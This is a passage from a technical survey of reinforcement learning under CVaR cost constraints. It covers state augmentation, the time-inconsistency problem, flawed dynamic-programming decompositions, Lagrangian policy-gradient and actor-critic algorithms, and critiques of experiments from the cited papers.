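The expected return of this process is the expected reward minus (λ/ε) · E[(Z − ν)₊]. Apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, this is what the agent should maximize for the given ν and λ. The agent can therefore use any method for ordinary decision processes, including an actor-critic whose policy and critic both take s as an input.

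Dividing by γ keeps the allowance in current units. Suppose γ = 0.9, ν = 10, and an episode of three steps has costs of 1, 0 and 15. The allowance goes from 10 to (10 − 1)/0.9 = 10, then to 10/0.9 = 11.11, and then to (11.11 − 15)/0.9 = −4.32. The overshoot of 4.32 is counted after three steps, so it is discounted by 0.9³, which gives 3.15. Calculating the discounted total directly gives the same result, since Z = 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 15 = 13.15, which is 3.15 above ν.

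Without the division, the policy would also need the time as an input. A cost of 15 uses up 15 units of the original allowance at the first step but only 12.15 at the third, so the same leftover allowance covers more cost later in the episode. Rescaling s at every step corrects for this, provided that the reward and the cost have the same discount factor, as they do in Chow and colleagues' version. If the factors differ, the relative weight of reward and cost changes during the episode, and the state must include the time.

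In the fast/cautious example, with ν = 1 and γ = 1, the allowance when the policy chooses is −1 after a first cost of 2 and 1 after a first cost of 0. Going fast earns 1 in either case, but it adds λ/0.2 = 5λ to the final penalty after a first cost of 2 and nothing after a first cost of 0. For any λ above 0.2, the best policy therefore goes fast only after a first cost of 0, which earns 0.9 on average.

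The example also shows how such an agent behaves in general when costs are non-negative. Once s is below zero, each further unit of cost adds λ/ε to the penalty, so the agent weighs reward against cost at that fixed rate. If s is larger than any cost the rest of the episode could bring, the episode cannot end up in the tail and the penalty will be zero, so the agent can ignore cost. This may surprise a user who expects the limit to make the agent careful at all times.

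A practical drawback is that the penalty arrives only at the end of the episode. An action that uses up the allowance at step 10 of a 1000-step episode has no immediate consequence, and the learner has to work out much later which actions were responsible. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the same sparse signal when CVaR is the objective, where every step but the last has a reward of zero. Chow and colleagues have the same problem when they update λ, because their estimate of how far the policy is from the limit changes only at the end of an episode. Some later methods spread the penalty over the steps.

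### Why the limit cannot be applied afresh at each step

Rechecking the CVaR limit at every step without changing the state is simpler, but it fails in the fast/cautious example whether or not the limit includes past costs. If the limit covers only future costs, the agent may go fast after either first cost, because going fast costs 1 for certain and the limit is 1.5. The agent then always goes fast, so its total cost is 3 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, and its CVaR from the start is 2, which is above the limit. If the limit also covers past costs, no action satisfies it after a first cost of 2, even though some policy meets the limit from the start.

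The underlying problem is time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is optimal from the start of an episode need not be optimal from a later point in it. Bäuerle and Ott give an example with ε = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and two steps. At the first step the agent can incur a cost of 0.5 to reach a safe state, or wait for free. If it waits, half the time it lands in a state that costs 1 at the second step, and half the time it faces the original choice again. Waiting both times has a discounted cost of 0.4 in the unlucky half of episodes and 0 in the lucky half, so CVaR is 0.4. Waiting once and then choosing the safe state raises the discounted cost in the lucky half to 0.2, but CVaR is still 0.4 because the lucky half isn't in the tail. The two plans are therefore equally good from the start, but at the second step choosing the safe state is worse than waiting because there is no later cost to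 avoid.

Dynamic programming requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal in its own right. Plans that are optimal for CVaR may not have this property, so dynamic programming cannot be applied to CVaR directly. Adding the remaining allowance to the state restores the property because, once ν is chosen, the rest of the best plan is also the best plan for the updated allowance. Bäuerle and Ott describe this as a time-consistent interpretation of CVaR, in which the decision maker commits to a threshold instead of a tail fraction.

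The relevant tail fraction then changes during the episode. After a first cost of 2 in the fast/cautious example, every continuation is in the tail, so the fraction is 1 and the agent should evaluate continuations by their mean cost. A first cost of 0 has probability 0.9, and the tail includes only 0.1 of probability from this case, so the fraction is 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

### A decomposition that works only for a given policy

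This suggests putting the current tail fraction into the state instead of the allowance. The tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a modest grid can cover it. The formula behind the idea, which comes from work by Pflug and Pichler, applies the reweighting from the previous section to the next state instead of to whole episodes. If the next state is i with probability pᵢ, then

CVaR(Z) at ε = max over w of Σ pᵢwᵢ · (CVaR of Z given i, at tail fraction εwᵢ),

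where the weights lie between 0 and 1/ε and the sum of pᵢwᵢ is 1. For the policy that earns 0.9, the weights are 5 after a first cost of 2 and 5/9 after a first cost of 0. The sum is 0.1 × 5 × 2 + 0.9 × (5/9) × 1 = 1.5, as it should be.

A 2015 paper by Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar and colleagues turned this formula into a dynamic program for finding the policy with the best CVaR, and many later papers built on it. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the program can return the wrong answer no matter how fine the grid is. The formula is correct for computing the CVaR of a given policy but fails when the program also chooses the actions.

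Their counterexample uses rewards, so CVaR is the average of the worst outcomes and higher is better. With ε = 0.5, the agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. B always gives a reward of 10. In A, the agent chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With the safe action, the worst half of episodes all give 0, so CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the −50 outcomes, which have probability 0.2, and enough of the 10s to make up the remaining 0.3, so CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the program returns 4.

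The error comes from the order of the choices. Computing a policy's CVaR means fixing the policy first and then finding the weights that are worst for it. The program instead picks the best action separately for each tail fraction, as though the agent could see the weights and respond to them. It gets 4 when the reweighted probability of A is 0.6. The tail fraction is then also 0.6, where the gamble and the safe action are both worth 0, so the total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Other weights lower the total to 0 for the safe action and to −14 for the gamble, but no single set of weights brings both below 4. Since the two actions tie at the weights that give 4, the program could even return the gamble.

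The error is dangerous because the program makes the tail look better than it is. If the user required a CVaR of at least 2 in this example, the program would report success even though no policy meets that requirement.

Hau and colleagues stress that methods that track accumulated reward or cost are unaffected, including the one in the 2018 paper by Chow and colleagues. They also examine the same kind of decomposition for other risk measures. A corrected version for VaR works for optimization as well, but the version that Ni and Lai proposed for entropic value-at-risk is wrong even for a given policy.

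Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policies whose actions depend on the tail fraction. The program can assign such a policy a value higher than its true CVaR, because the weights used at different points of the episode may not form one consistent reweighting of whole episodes. They also construct a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting tail fraction. This weakens one advantage of the approach, which was that a policy could be trained once and ε chosen afterwards. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk.

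### Two later designs

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, add the quantile level of the cost so far to the policy's input. A level of 0.9 means the agent has incurred more cost by this point than it does on about 90% of its visits to the same state. Their algorithm, RAC, trains a network to predict the distribution of past cost at each state. The network is invertible, so it can convert an observed cost into a level. The level always lies between 0 and 1, but the same level can correspond to a different cost as the policy changes during training.

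The paper measures how much adding the cost so far to the state helps on a ten-step toy task with a cost limit of 15. It enumerates policies instead of training them, so the figures compare what policies with and without this input can achieve.

| Tail fraction ε | Best return, state only | Best return, state and quantile level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected cost) | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 0.5 | 12.07 | 14.40 |
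| 0.1 | 9.40 | 13.93 |

As in the fast/cautious example, memory is worth nothing under an expected-cost limit. At ε = 0.1 it raises the return by almost half.

The results on larger tasks are harder to interpret. The next table compares RAC with WCSAC, the 2021 algorithm whose policy takes only the state as input, on two simulated navigation tasks with a CVaR limit of 25. Each cell gives the mean reward, followed by the mean cost of the worst ε of 100 test episodes.

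| Task | ε | WCSAC | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.9 | 6.0 / 39.4 | 2.0 / 15.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.5 | 2.3 / 32.0 | −3.1 / 16.3 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.1 | 4.1 / 25.0 | −3.7 / 20.0 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.9 | 14.0 / 27.6 | −5.2 / 8.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.5 | 7.0 / 42.8 | −22.5 / 12.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.1 | 5.1 / 46.2 | −28.8 / 13.0 |

RAC meets all six limits and WCSAC misses five, so Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that RAC outperforms WCSAC. But RAC earns less reward in every row, and its reward is negative in five rows, a poor result when the aim is to reach a destination. It also leaves much of the permitted cost unused. One likely reason is that RAC replaces the limit on the whole episode with a stricter one at each state, which adds a quantile of the past cost to a quantile of the future cost. The sum is a valid upper bound however past and future costs are related, so it tends to be too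 cautious. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the quantile level, because the algorithms also differ in several other ways.

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the accumulated cost itself to the state and use it to decide when to penalize the agent. The agent receives no penalty while the total is within a cap. In their CVaR variant, the step that crosses the cap incurs a penalty of λ times the overshoot, and each later step incurs λ times its own cost. The penalties add up to λ(Z − cap)₊, much like the final penalty in Chow and colleagues' process, but the agent receives them as it incurs the cost.

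Their constraint bounds E[(Z − cap)₊], the expected excess over a fixed number, not CVaR itself, although they call it a CVaR constraint. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, an expected excess of at most β guarantees a CVaR of at most cap + β/ε. This bound may be loose because the method never adjusts the threshold. The user also doesn't choose β. The theorem shows only that each λ corresponds to some β, which shrinks to zero as λ grows.

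Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small task that has an expected-cost limit of 4. Two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. The policy must choose each route with a probability of at least 0.1. The usual penalty on all cost has to reach λ = 2.6 before the agent prefers the third route, because it penalizes that route too. A penalty only on routes that exceed the limit needs λ = 1.1. Both methods end with the same policy, though, which has a mean reward of 4. A policy that took the first two routes half the time would have a mean reward of 5.5 and a mean cost of exactly 4. In their CVaR experiment, on a simulated task of merging into traffic, they report only marginally better reward and cost than WCSAC.

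### The price, and policies without memory

The usual objection to tracking cost is that it makes the state space much larger. Godbout and Durand note that researchers consider such methods inefficient because they need values over an unbounded, continuous range. How much the state space grows depends on the cost signal. If each of T steps costs 0 or 1, the running total without discounting takes at most T + 1 values. With discounting, nearly every sequence of costs can give a different total, so there may be up to 2^T totals. The rescaled allowance can also become too large to be a convenient input for a neural network. At γ = 0.99, an unused allowance of 10 grows to about 1500 after 500 steps.

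When costs are non-negative, the exact value of s doesn't affect the best action if s is below zero, or if it is above the largest cost that could still occur. A designer can therefore clip s to the interval between these two values without changing the best policy. If no step costs more than 1 and γ = 0.99, the interval runs from 0 to 100.

During deployment, the agent also has to measure its costs as it acts. A simulator can report every scrape, but a real robot may not detect them all.

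Many deep-learning methods leave out the cost so far and train a policy that sees only the original state. Luo and Delage say they do this for simplicity, and they cite several papers in which such policies worked well in practice. In many tasks, leaving out the cost probably makes little difference. For instance, if a serious accident ends the episode, the agent has no decisions left in which to use the memory of it. But convergence proofs for these methods cover only policies of this kind, so in the fast/cautious example a learner without memory could converge and still earn 0.1.

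A result by Lim and Malik (2022) makes the restriction look less severe. As Luo and Delage report it, CVaR-optimal policies generally depend on history, but if some policy without memory is optimal, a learned model of its return quantiles is enough to recover the optimal history-dependent policy. This condition fails in the fast/cautious example, where no policy without memory is optimal. The result also concerns CVaR as an objective, so it does not directly apply when CVaR is a constraint.

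## Updating the policy, the threshold and the multiplier by gradients

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula leaves a problem with two unknowns, the policy and the threshold variable ν, and one condition, H(Z, ν) ≤ d. Ordinary policy-gradient training has no place for such a condition, because it only moves parameters in the direction that improves an average. A Lagrangian makes the condition part of the average by putting a price on it. Let θ be the policy's parameters, R the reward return and λ ≥ 0 the multiplier. In the reward notation used so far, the function that Chow and colleagues work with is

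L(θ, ν, λ) = −E[R] + λ · (ν + E[(Z − ν)₊]/ε − d).

The bracket is H(Z, ν) − d, the amount by which H exceeds the limit. For a given policy and threshold, L is linear in λ. If H is above d, raising λ increases L without bound, and if H is below d, L is largest at λ = 0. The algorithm therefore changes θ and ν to lower L and changes λ to raise it, searching for a saddle point, where no small change in θ and ν lowers L and no small change in λ raises it. A saddle point satisfies the limit, but the best constrained policy may not correspond to any saddle point, which is the subject of the next section.

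### The three gradients

The gradient with respect to λ is H(Z, ν) − d, so gradient ascent raises λ when H is above the limit d and lowers it when H is below d.

For ν, the slope of H from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives

λ · (1 − P(Z ≥ ν)/ε).

Moving down this slope raises ν if more than a fraction ε of episodes reach it and lowers ν if fewer do.

The gradient for θ is harder, because θ affects L only through the probabilities of the episodes. Let P(ξ) be the probability of an episode ξ, and let f(ξ) be any number that depends only on what happened in it. Then the expected value of f is Σ P(ξ)f(ξ), and its gradient is

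Σ ∇P(ξ) · f(ξ) = Σ P(ξ) · ∇log P(ξ) · f(ξ),

which is again an expected value, so the agent can estimate it by averaging over episodes. P(ξ) is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and environment probabilities, which don't. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient. What remains is the score of the episode, g(ξ), the sum over its steps of the gradient of log π(action | state). Taking f to be the episode's full contribution to L gives

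∇L = E[ g(ξ) · ( −R + (λ/ε)(Z − ν)₊ ) ].

The agent needs no model of the environment for this, only its own action probabilities and the totals of each episode. Suppose a policy with one parameter θ chooses "fast" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise "cautious". The score is 1 − p after a fast choice and −p after a cautious one. If a fast episode has a high cost, the penalty times 1 − p is positive, so a step down the gradient lowers θ and makes "fast" less likely.

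The VaR also shifts when θ changes, but the formula needs no term for this shift. When ν minimizes H, a small change in ν has no first-order effect on H, so only the direct effect of θ matters. Economists call this the envelope theorem. If ν is far from the VaR, however, the formula gives the gradient of H at the wrong ν.

### One iteration of the trajectory algorithm

The simpler algorithm in the paper updates everything from complete episodes. In each iteration it does the following, where ζ with a subscript is a step size:

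1. Run the current policy for N episodes from the starting state, and record R, Z and the score g of each.
2. Count the episodes with Z ≥ ν. If there are n of them, replace ν by ν − ζ_ν · λ(1 − n/(Nε)).
3. Replace θ by θ − ζ_θ · (1/N) Σ gⱼ · (−Rⱼ + (λ/ε)(Zⱼ − ν)₊).
4. Replace λ by λ + ζ_λ · (ν − d + (1/(Nε)) Σ (Zⱼ − ν)₊).

All three updates use the same batch of episodes and the values of ν, θ and λ from before the iteration. Every episode contributes its reward to the policy step, but only episodes whose cost exceeds ν contribute a penalty. The threshold step depends on how many episodes have a cost of at least ν, not on how far their costs exceed it.

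For example, suppose ten episodes have costs of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 12, with ε = 0.2, d = 7, ν = 4.5 and λ = 0.5.

| Cost of the episode | Reaches ν? | Excess over ν | Penalty in the policy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (seven episodes) | no | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | yes | 3.5 | 8.75 |
| 12 | yes | 7.5 | 18.75 |

Three of the ten episodes reach ν, when only two should. The slope with respect to ν is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.3/0.2) = −0.25, and ν rises. The estimate of H is 4.5 + 11.5/2 = 10.25, which exceeds the limit by 3.25, so λ rises by 3.25 step sizes. The two highest costs average 10, and the estimate is 0.25 higher because ν is too low. In the policy step, the episode that cost 12 counts fifteen times as much against its actions as the episode that cost 5.

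The threshold ν moves unevenly when N is small. With N = 1 and ε = 0.05, an episode that reaches ν raises it by 19λ times the step size, and any other episode lowers it by λ times the step size. These moves balance when one episode in twenty reaches ν, as they should, but ν drifts down slowly and occasionally jumps up.

### Step sizes, boundaries and the doubling of the cap

Chow and colleagues require each sequence of step sizes to shrink slowly enough that its sum is infinite, so that the algorithm can reach any point. Each sequence must also shrink fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite, so that the noise dies out. They also require the step for λ to become negligible next to the step for θ, and the step for θ negligible next to the step for ν.

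The speeds follow this order because each update relies on the faster ones. The policy step needs a threshold that suits the current policy. For a fixed policy, L is convex in ν, so ν easily converges to the minimum if the policy stays nearly fixed. The multiplier should respond to the tail cost that the policy settles at under the current value of λ. If λ moved as quickly as θ, it would keep rising while the policy was still reacting to the last increase, and would overshoot. The convergence proof likewise treats the slower variables as constants and the faster ones as already settled.

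In practice, the step sizes separate slowly. Steps of k^(−0.6) for ν, k^(−0.8) for θ and k^(−1) for λ at iteration k satisfy all the conditions, but after a million iterations the step for λ is still about a sixteenth of the step for θ, so the policy can hardly be treated as settled when the multiplier is updated. The theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many iterations, so anyone with a finite budget has to tune the ratios by experiment.

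If an update moves θ, ν or λ outside its bounded region, the algorithm projects it back. The user chooses the region for θ. For ν, it is the interval from −c/(1 − γ) to c/(1 − γ), which contains every possible discounted cost if no single step costs more than c in absolute value. The interval for λ runs from 0 to a cap. It excludes negative values because they would reward the agent for exceeding the limit.

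The cap on λ can make the algorithm appear to have converged while the policy still violates the limit. If the policy is over the limit when λ reaches the cap, each update raises λ and the projection returns it to the cap, so the values stop changing. Chow and colleagues call this a "spurious fixed point". If λ ends up at the cap, they double the cap and continue.

They add that λ can grow without bound only if no policy meets the limit. That would follow if training found the best policy for every λ, but it finds only local optima. If training arrives at a policy whose tail cost is above d and no small change of θ can reduce that cost, raising λ increases the penalty without helping the agent reduce the violation. The cap would then keep doubling even if a very different policy satisfied the limit. A multiplier that keeps growing can therefore mean either that no policy meets the limit or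 that training is stuck at a bad local optimum.

### A threshold that stalls when λ is small

The step for ν contains the factor λ, which is correct for a gradient of L because ν has no effect on L when λ is 0. As a result, ν barely moves while λ is small. With ε = 0.05, a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, an ordinary episode lowers ν by 0.001.

Suppose that every episode has a cost of 5, that d = 10 and that training starts with ν = 0 and λ = 0. The policy's CVaR is 5, well within the limit. But H(Z, 0) is 5/0.05 = 100, so λ rises by 90 step sizes in the first iteration, and the policy is soon penalized by 20λ for every unit of cost. ν begins to climb towards 5 only when λ has grown. H then falls to 5 and λ comes down again. Meanwhile, the agent may have given up reward to reduce a cost that was already within the limit.

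A stalled threshold can cause false alarms like this one, but apart from sampling noise it can't hide a violation, because H is never below CVaR. Dividing the threshold step by λ would remove the false alarms without changing the minimizing ν, which is the same for every positive λ. Starting ν near the VaR of the initial policy would also help.

### Updating before the episode ends

A whole-episode score adds up the noise of every action, so gradient estimates become very noisy when episodes are long. The actor-critic algorithms in the same paper reduce this noise with a critic that predicts the rest of L from the current state. They run on the augmented state, in which s is the remaining cost allowance and starts at ν. The critic is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and s.

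At every time step, the algorithm computes the temporal-difference error, which is the cost just incurred plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state, minus its prediction before the step. The algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce this error, and makes the action less likely under the policy if the error is positive, meaning the outcome was worse than the critic predicted. The critic has a larger step size than ν, θ or λ, so the algorithm now updates at four different speeds.

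What remains is to update ν, whose gradient depends on whether the whole episode's cost reaches ν. Chow and colleagues give two solutions.

The perturbation-based version evaluates the critic at the starting state with the allowance set to ν + Δ and then to ν − Δ, where Δ is a small shift. The difference between the two predictions, divided by 2Δ, estimates the slope of the penalty. For example, let λ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.1, and suppose the critic predicts 6.2 at ν − Δ and 6.0 at ν + Δ. The slope is −1, so the gradient of L is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and ν should rise. This method works at every time step, but dividing by a small Δ magnifies the critic's errors. In this example, an error of 0.05 in one prediction changes the slope by 0.25.

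The semi-trajectory version updates ν only at the end of each episode. If the allowance has run out by then, ν increases by λ(1/ε − 1) times the step size. Otherwise, it decreases by λ times the step size. The policy and the critic still learn at every step.

These two estimates can differ even with a perfect critic. The policy takes s as input, so starting with a larger allowance also changes how the agent behaves. The critic's predictions include that change in behavior, but the end-of-episode check leaves it out. By the envelope theorem again, the change doesn't affect the slope once the policy is optimal for every allowance near ν. But ν moves faster than the policy, so the policy isn't optimal for most of training. L also need not be convex in ν when behavior depends on ν, so the argument that ν easily reaches its minimizing value is weaker here than in the trajectory algorithm.

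### What the convergence theorems promise

For the trajectory algorithm, Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy for the constrained problem. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, that the action probabilities vary smoothly with θ, and that at least one policy keeps the conditional value-at-risk strictly below the limit. They approximate the noisy updates by a differential equation and show that its solutions converge to a local saddle point of L.

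"Locally optimal" means that no small change of θ increases the expected reward while keeping the policy within the limit. The theorem covers whatever class of policies the user picked, with or without the accumulated cost as an input. It gives no convergence rate, so the user can't predict from it how many episodes training will take or how far above the limit the policy may be when training stops.

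The actor-critic theorem needs two further assumptions that are unlikely to hold exactly. One is that the critic's error shrinks to zero, and in the perturbation-based version it must shrink faster than Δ. But a critic built from a fixed set of features usually has some error that training can't remove.

The theorem also assumes that the agent draws states and actions from the discounted occupation measure, in which a visit at step k has weight (1 − γ)γ^k. An agent that learns from each step as it acts weights all steps equally, so it overweights late ones. For example, with γ = 0.95 and an episode that ends at step 10, the final step should make up 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 3%, of the samples, but it is one of eleven, or about 9%. The overshoot is only visible at that final step, so the update to λ counts it about three times too heavily. Chow and colleagues acknowledge the gap, say they know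 of no rigorous proof for any discounted actor-critic of this type that learns as it acts, and leave a proof for their own algorithms to future work.

### Two experiments

Chow and colleagues first test the algorithms on a buyer who must decide when to purchase. The price starts at 1 and at each step doubles with probability 0.65 or halves with probability 0.35. Waiting costs 0.1 per step, the buyer has at most 20 steps, and the discount factor is 0.95. The aim is to keep the expected cost low while holding the CVaR of that same cost to at most 3 at ε = 0.05. They set N to 500,000 episodes and test each finished policy on 10,000 more.

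| Method | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 1.177 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 1.997 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, perturbation-based | 1.326 | 2.145 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit, semi-trajectory | 1.343 | 2.208 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 4.006 |

All three algorithms with a CVaR limit satisfied it, and the two without a limit would have broken it. The last row is a variant for chance constraints, which replaces ν with the user's limit and applies a penalty of λ to any episode that reaches that limit. Its policy had a VaR of 2.300, within the limit of 3, but a CVaR of 4.006, which illustrates that a percentile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

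The constrained policies are more cautious than the constraint requires. The policy-gradient version had a 70% higher mean cost and a CVaR of 2, although the limit was 3. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optimality, and the saddle-point conditions support that explanation. If λ were positive at a converged point, ν would have to minimize H and H would have to equal d, so CVaR would be exactly 3. A converged policy with a CVaR below 3 must therefore have λ = 0 and be a local optimum of the unconstrained problem. Presumably the penalty drove the policy into a safe region early in training, and the policy stayed there after the penalty had gone. The other possibility is that training stopped before it had converged.

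The printed cost formula is also inconsistent with the results, because it charges the buyer the larger of the price and 5, and no policy could then have a mean cost as low as 1.177. The description in words suggests that 5 is instead a cap on the price, but then buying immediately would always cost exactly 1, which is lower than every mean and every CVaR in the table. Either the description contains another error or none of the algorithms found the simplest good policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the limit changes behavior than that the algorithms find good policies.

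The second experiment uses a simulator built from real website data, in which each user sees up to 15 advertisements in a row. The agent picks one of four types of advertisement each time and earns a reward of 1 for a click, with a discount factor of 0.98. The stated limit requires the mean return of the worst 5% of users to be at least 0.12.

| Method | Mean return | Reported CVaR of the return |
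|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 0.396 | 0.037 |
| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 0.287 | 0.126 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 0.581 | 0 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 0.253 | 0.137 |

Both constrained methods end with a reported CVaR just above 0.12 and lose 28% and 56% of the mean return. But this CVaR cannot be the average over the worst 5% of users. A single click is worth at least 0.73 even after discounting, so with a mean return of 0.287, at least 60% of users never click, and the average over the worst 5% is exactly 0. The figures fit an average over the lowest 95% of users, so the tail fraction and the confidence level were probably swapped somewhere. If so, the constraint made the agent rely less on a few users who click many times, which may be useful to an advertiser but has little to do with protection against rare bad outcomes.

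### Running averages or growing batches

*Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (Prashanth, 2018), first presented at a conference in 2014, treats nearly the same problem without discounting. The agent acts until it reaches a terminal state, and must minimize the mean of one total cost while keeping the CVaR of another under a limit. Prashanth keeps a separate estimate of the CVaR and gives two ways to maintain it.

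The stochastic-approximation algorithm runs only one episode per iteration. It raises or lowers its VaR estimate depending on whether the episode's cost reached it, and it estimates CVaR with a running average of ν + (Z − ν)₊/ε. The multiplier then moves by the difference between that average and the limit. One episode gives very little information about the tail, but the running estimates retain information from earlier episodes, and the shrinking steps average out the noise. Because those episodes came from earlier policies, the estimates lag behind unless the policy changes slowly. Prashanth therefore updates the VaR estimate fastest, followed by the CVaR estimate, the policy and the multiplier, each at its own speed. The VaR step does not contain the factor λ, so it doesn't stall when λ is small.

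The mini-batch algorithm runs several episodes per iteration and estimates the CVaR from that batch, which removes the lag and leaves only two speeds. But errors no longer average out across batches, so Prashanth requires the batches to grow, for example as a power of the iteration number. If iteration n uses √n episodes, 10,000 iterations take about 667,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 at one episode per iteration. Even the last batch has only 100 episodes, of which five lie in the tail at ε = 0.05.

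For the policy step, Prashanth uses a formula for the gradient of CVaR from Aviv Tamar and colleagues. It averages (Z − VaR) times the score over the tail episodes, which is the penalty part of the θ gradient above with ν set to the VaR and λ left out. This formula is a better starting point for an implementation than the printed pseudo-code, which replaces the episode's own cost Z with a running average of costs. If the mean cost is 5, the VaR is 10 and a tail episode costs 20, the formula gives that episode a weight of 20 − 10 = 10, which makes its actions less likely. The pseudo-code gives a weight of 5 − 10 = −5, which would make them more likely.

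Prashanth outlines a proof of convergence to a local saddle point and reports no experiments. The paper also proposes variants with importance sampling, which makes costly episodes appear more often in the data.

### The CVaR penalty inside PPO

Plain policy gradients are a weak starting point by current standards. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman and colleagues (2017), reuses each batch for several updates and limits how far they can move an action's probability from its value when the batch was collected. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces CPPO, which adds a CVaR penalty to PPO.

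CPPO has no separate cost and instead requires the mean return of the worst fraction ε of episodes to be at least β. This is the usual constraint with Z = −R and d = −β, so the Lagrangian and its three gradients carry over, including the factor λ in the threshold step. For the reward, the policy step uses PPO's clipped objective with a critic. For the constraint, it uses the whole-episode score, as in Chow and colleagues' trajectory algorithm, multiplied by λ/ε times the shortfall below the threshold. PPO's clipping applies only to the reward part, so a single very bad episode can still cause the kind of large policy change that PPO was designed to prevent.

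The CVaR constraint is meant to make the agent more robust. Ying and colleagues prove that if the environment's transition probabilities change, the loss in expected return is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the size of the change times the "value function range", the gap in expected future return between the best and the worst state. They prove a similar bound for errors in what the agent observes, and conclude that an agent with a small range is robust to both. The bounds are loose. At γ = 0.99, a change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows a loss of almost twice the range. The theory makes it plausible that the constraint improves robustness, but meeting the constraint isn't guaranteed to reduce the range, because the range covers all states and the constraint concerns only the returns of episodes from their start.

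### When the limit moves

Ying and colleagues consider a fixed β unreasonable because returns change greatly during training. For example, a simulated robot's return may be almost zero before it can walk and in the thousands later. Ying and colleagues therefore reset β in every round to the mean of the worst K of the N returns from the previous round, with K/N larger than ε.

Suppose ε = 0.05 and K/N = 0.1, and that the lowest 5% of returns average 100 and the next 5% average 200. Then β is 150, and the policy misses its limit by 50. If the policy stays the same, it misses by 50 in the next round too, and λ keeps rising. Without improving, the policy can satisfy the limit only if the worst 10% of returns are all equal. If the policy gets worse, so that the two groups average 10 and 20, β falls to 15, which loosens the requirement.

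A moving limit of this kind keeps pushing the lowest returns up towards those just above them, with a weight that adjusts itself. That may well be a useful training aid where no natural limit exists. But it isn't a constraint in the sense that a CVaR limit with a fixed d is, because it doesn't define a set of acceptable policies. Nobody can check a finished policy against it, and a user who needs the worst 5% of returns to stay above 120 gets no assurance that they will. The convergence theorems don't apply either, since the problem changes in every round.

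The results fit this description. Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each of five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations.

| Robot | PPO | Chow-style policy gradient | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3372 ± 301 | 7 ± 4 | 3515 ± 247 |
| HalfCheetah | 3245 ± 947 | 929 ± 563 | 3681 ± 1121 |
| Walker2d | 2946 ± 944 | 597 ± 220 | 3194 ± 648 |
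| Swimmer | 122 ± 8 | 55 ± 19 | 183 ± 46 |
| Hopper | 2726 ± 886 | 1039 ± 21 | 3145 ± 158 |

CPPO has the highest mean on every robot, but its lead over PPO is smaller than PPO's standard deviation on all except Swimmer. On Ant, the lead is about half the standard deviation. A true constraint cannot raise the best achievable mean return, so any real gain must come from the penalty helping PPO to search. Ying and colleagues say that penalizing low-return episodes can benefit the average. The middle column is their neural-network version of an earlier algorithm by Chow and Ghavamzadeh. It performs about as badly as a plain policy gradient with no constraint, so the gap between it and CPPO mostly reflects the strength of PPO. The comparison also contains no tail averages, so it doesn't show whether CPPO improved the quantity it was meant to control.

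Ying and colleagues then changed the robots' mass or added random noise to their observations. CPPO kept a higher return than the other methods, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper. The plain and the Chow-style policy gradients hardly lost any return under these disturbances, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the small range of those policies' value functions. The policies were so poor that every state had a low value, so their return could not fall much further.

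## When the Lagrangian recovers the constrained optimum

Training with a multiplier replaces one constrained problem with a family of penalized problems, one for each λ. Let J(π) be the objective to be minimized, for instance −E[R], and let C(π) be the mean or the CVaR of the cost, whichever the limit applies to. The penalized problem is

D(λ) = min over π of J(π) + λ(C(π) − d).

For a policy within the limit, the penalty is zero or negative, so D(λ) never exceeds the constrained optimum. The highest D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is the dual value, and the amount by which it falls short of the constrained optimum is the duality gap. If there is a gap, even a perfect solver of the penalized problems may never produce the best constrained policy. (The "dual" decomposition that Godbout and Durand criticize is unrelated to this multiplier.)

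### Why expected-cost limits have no gap

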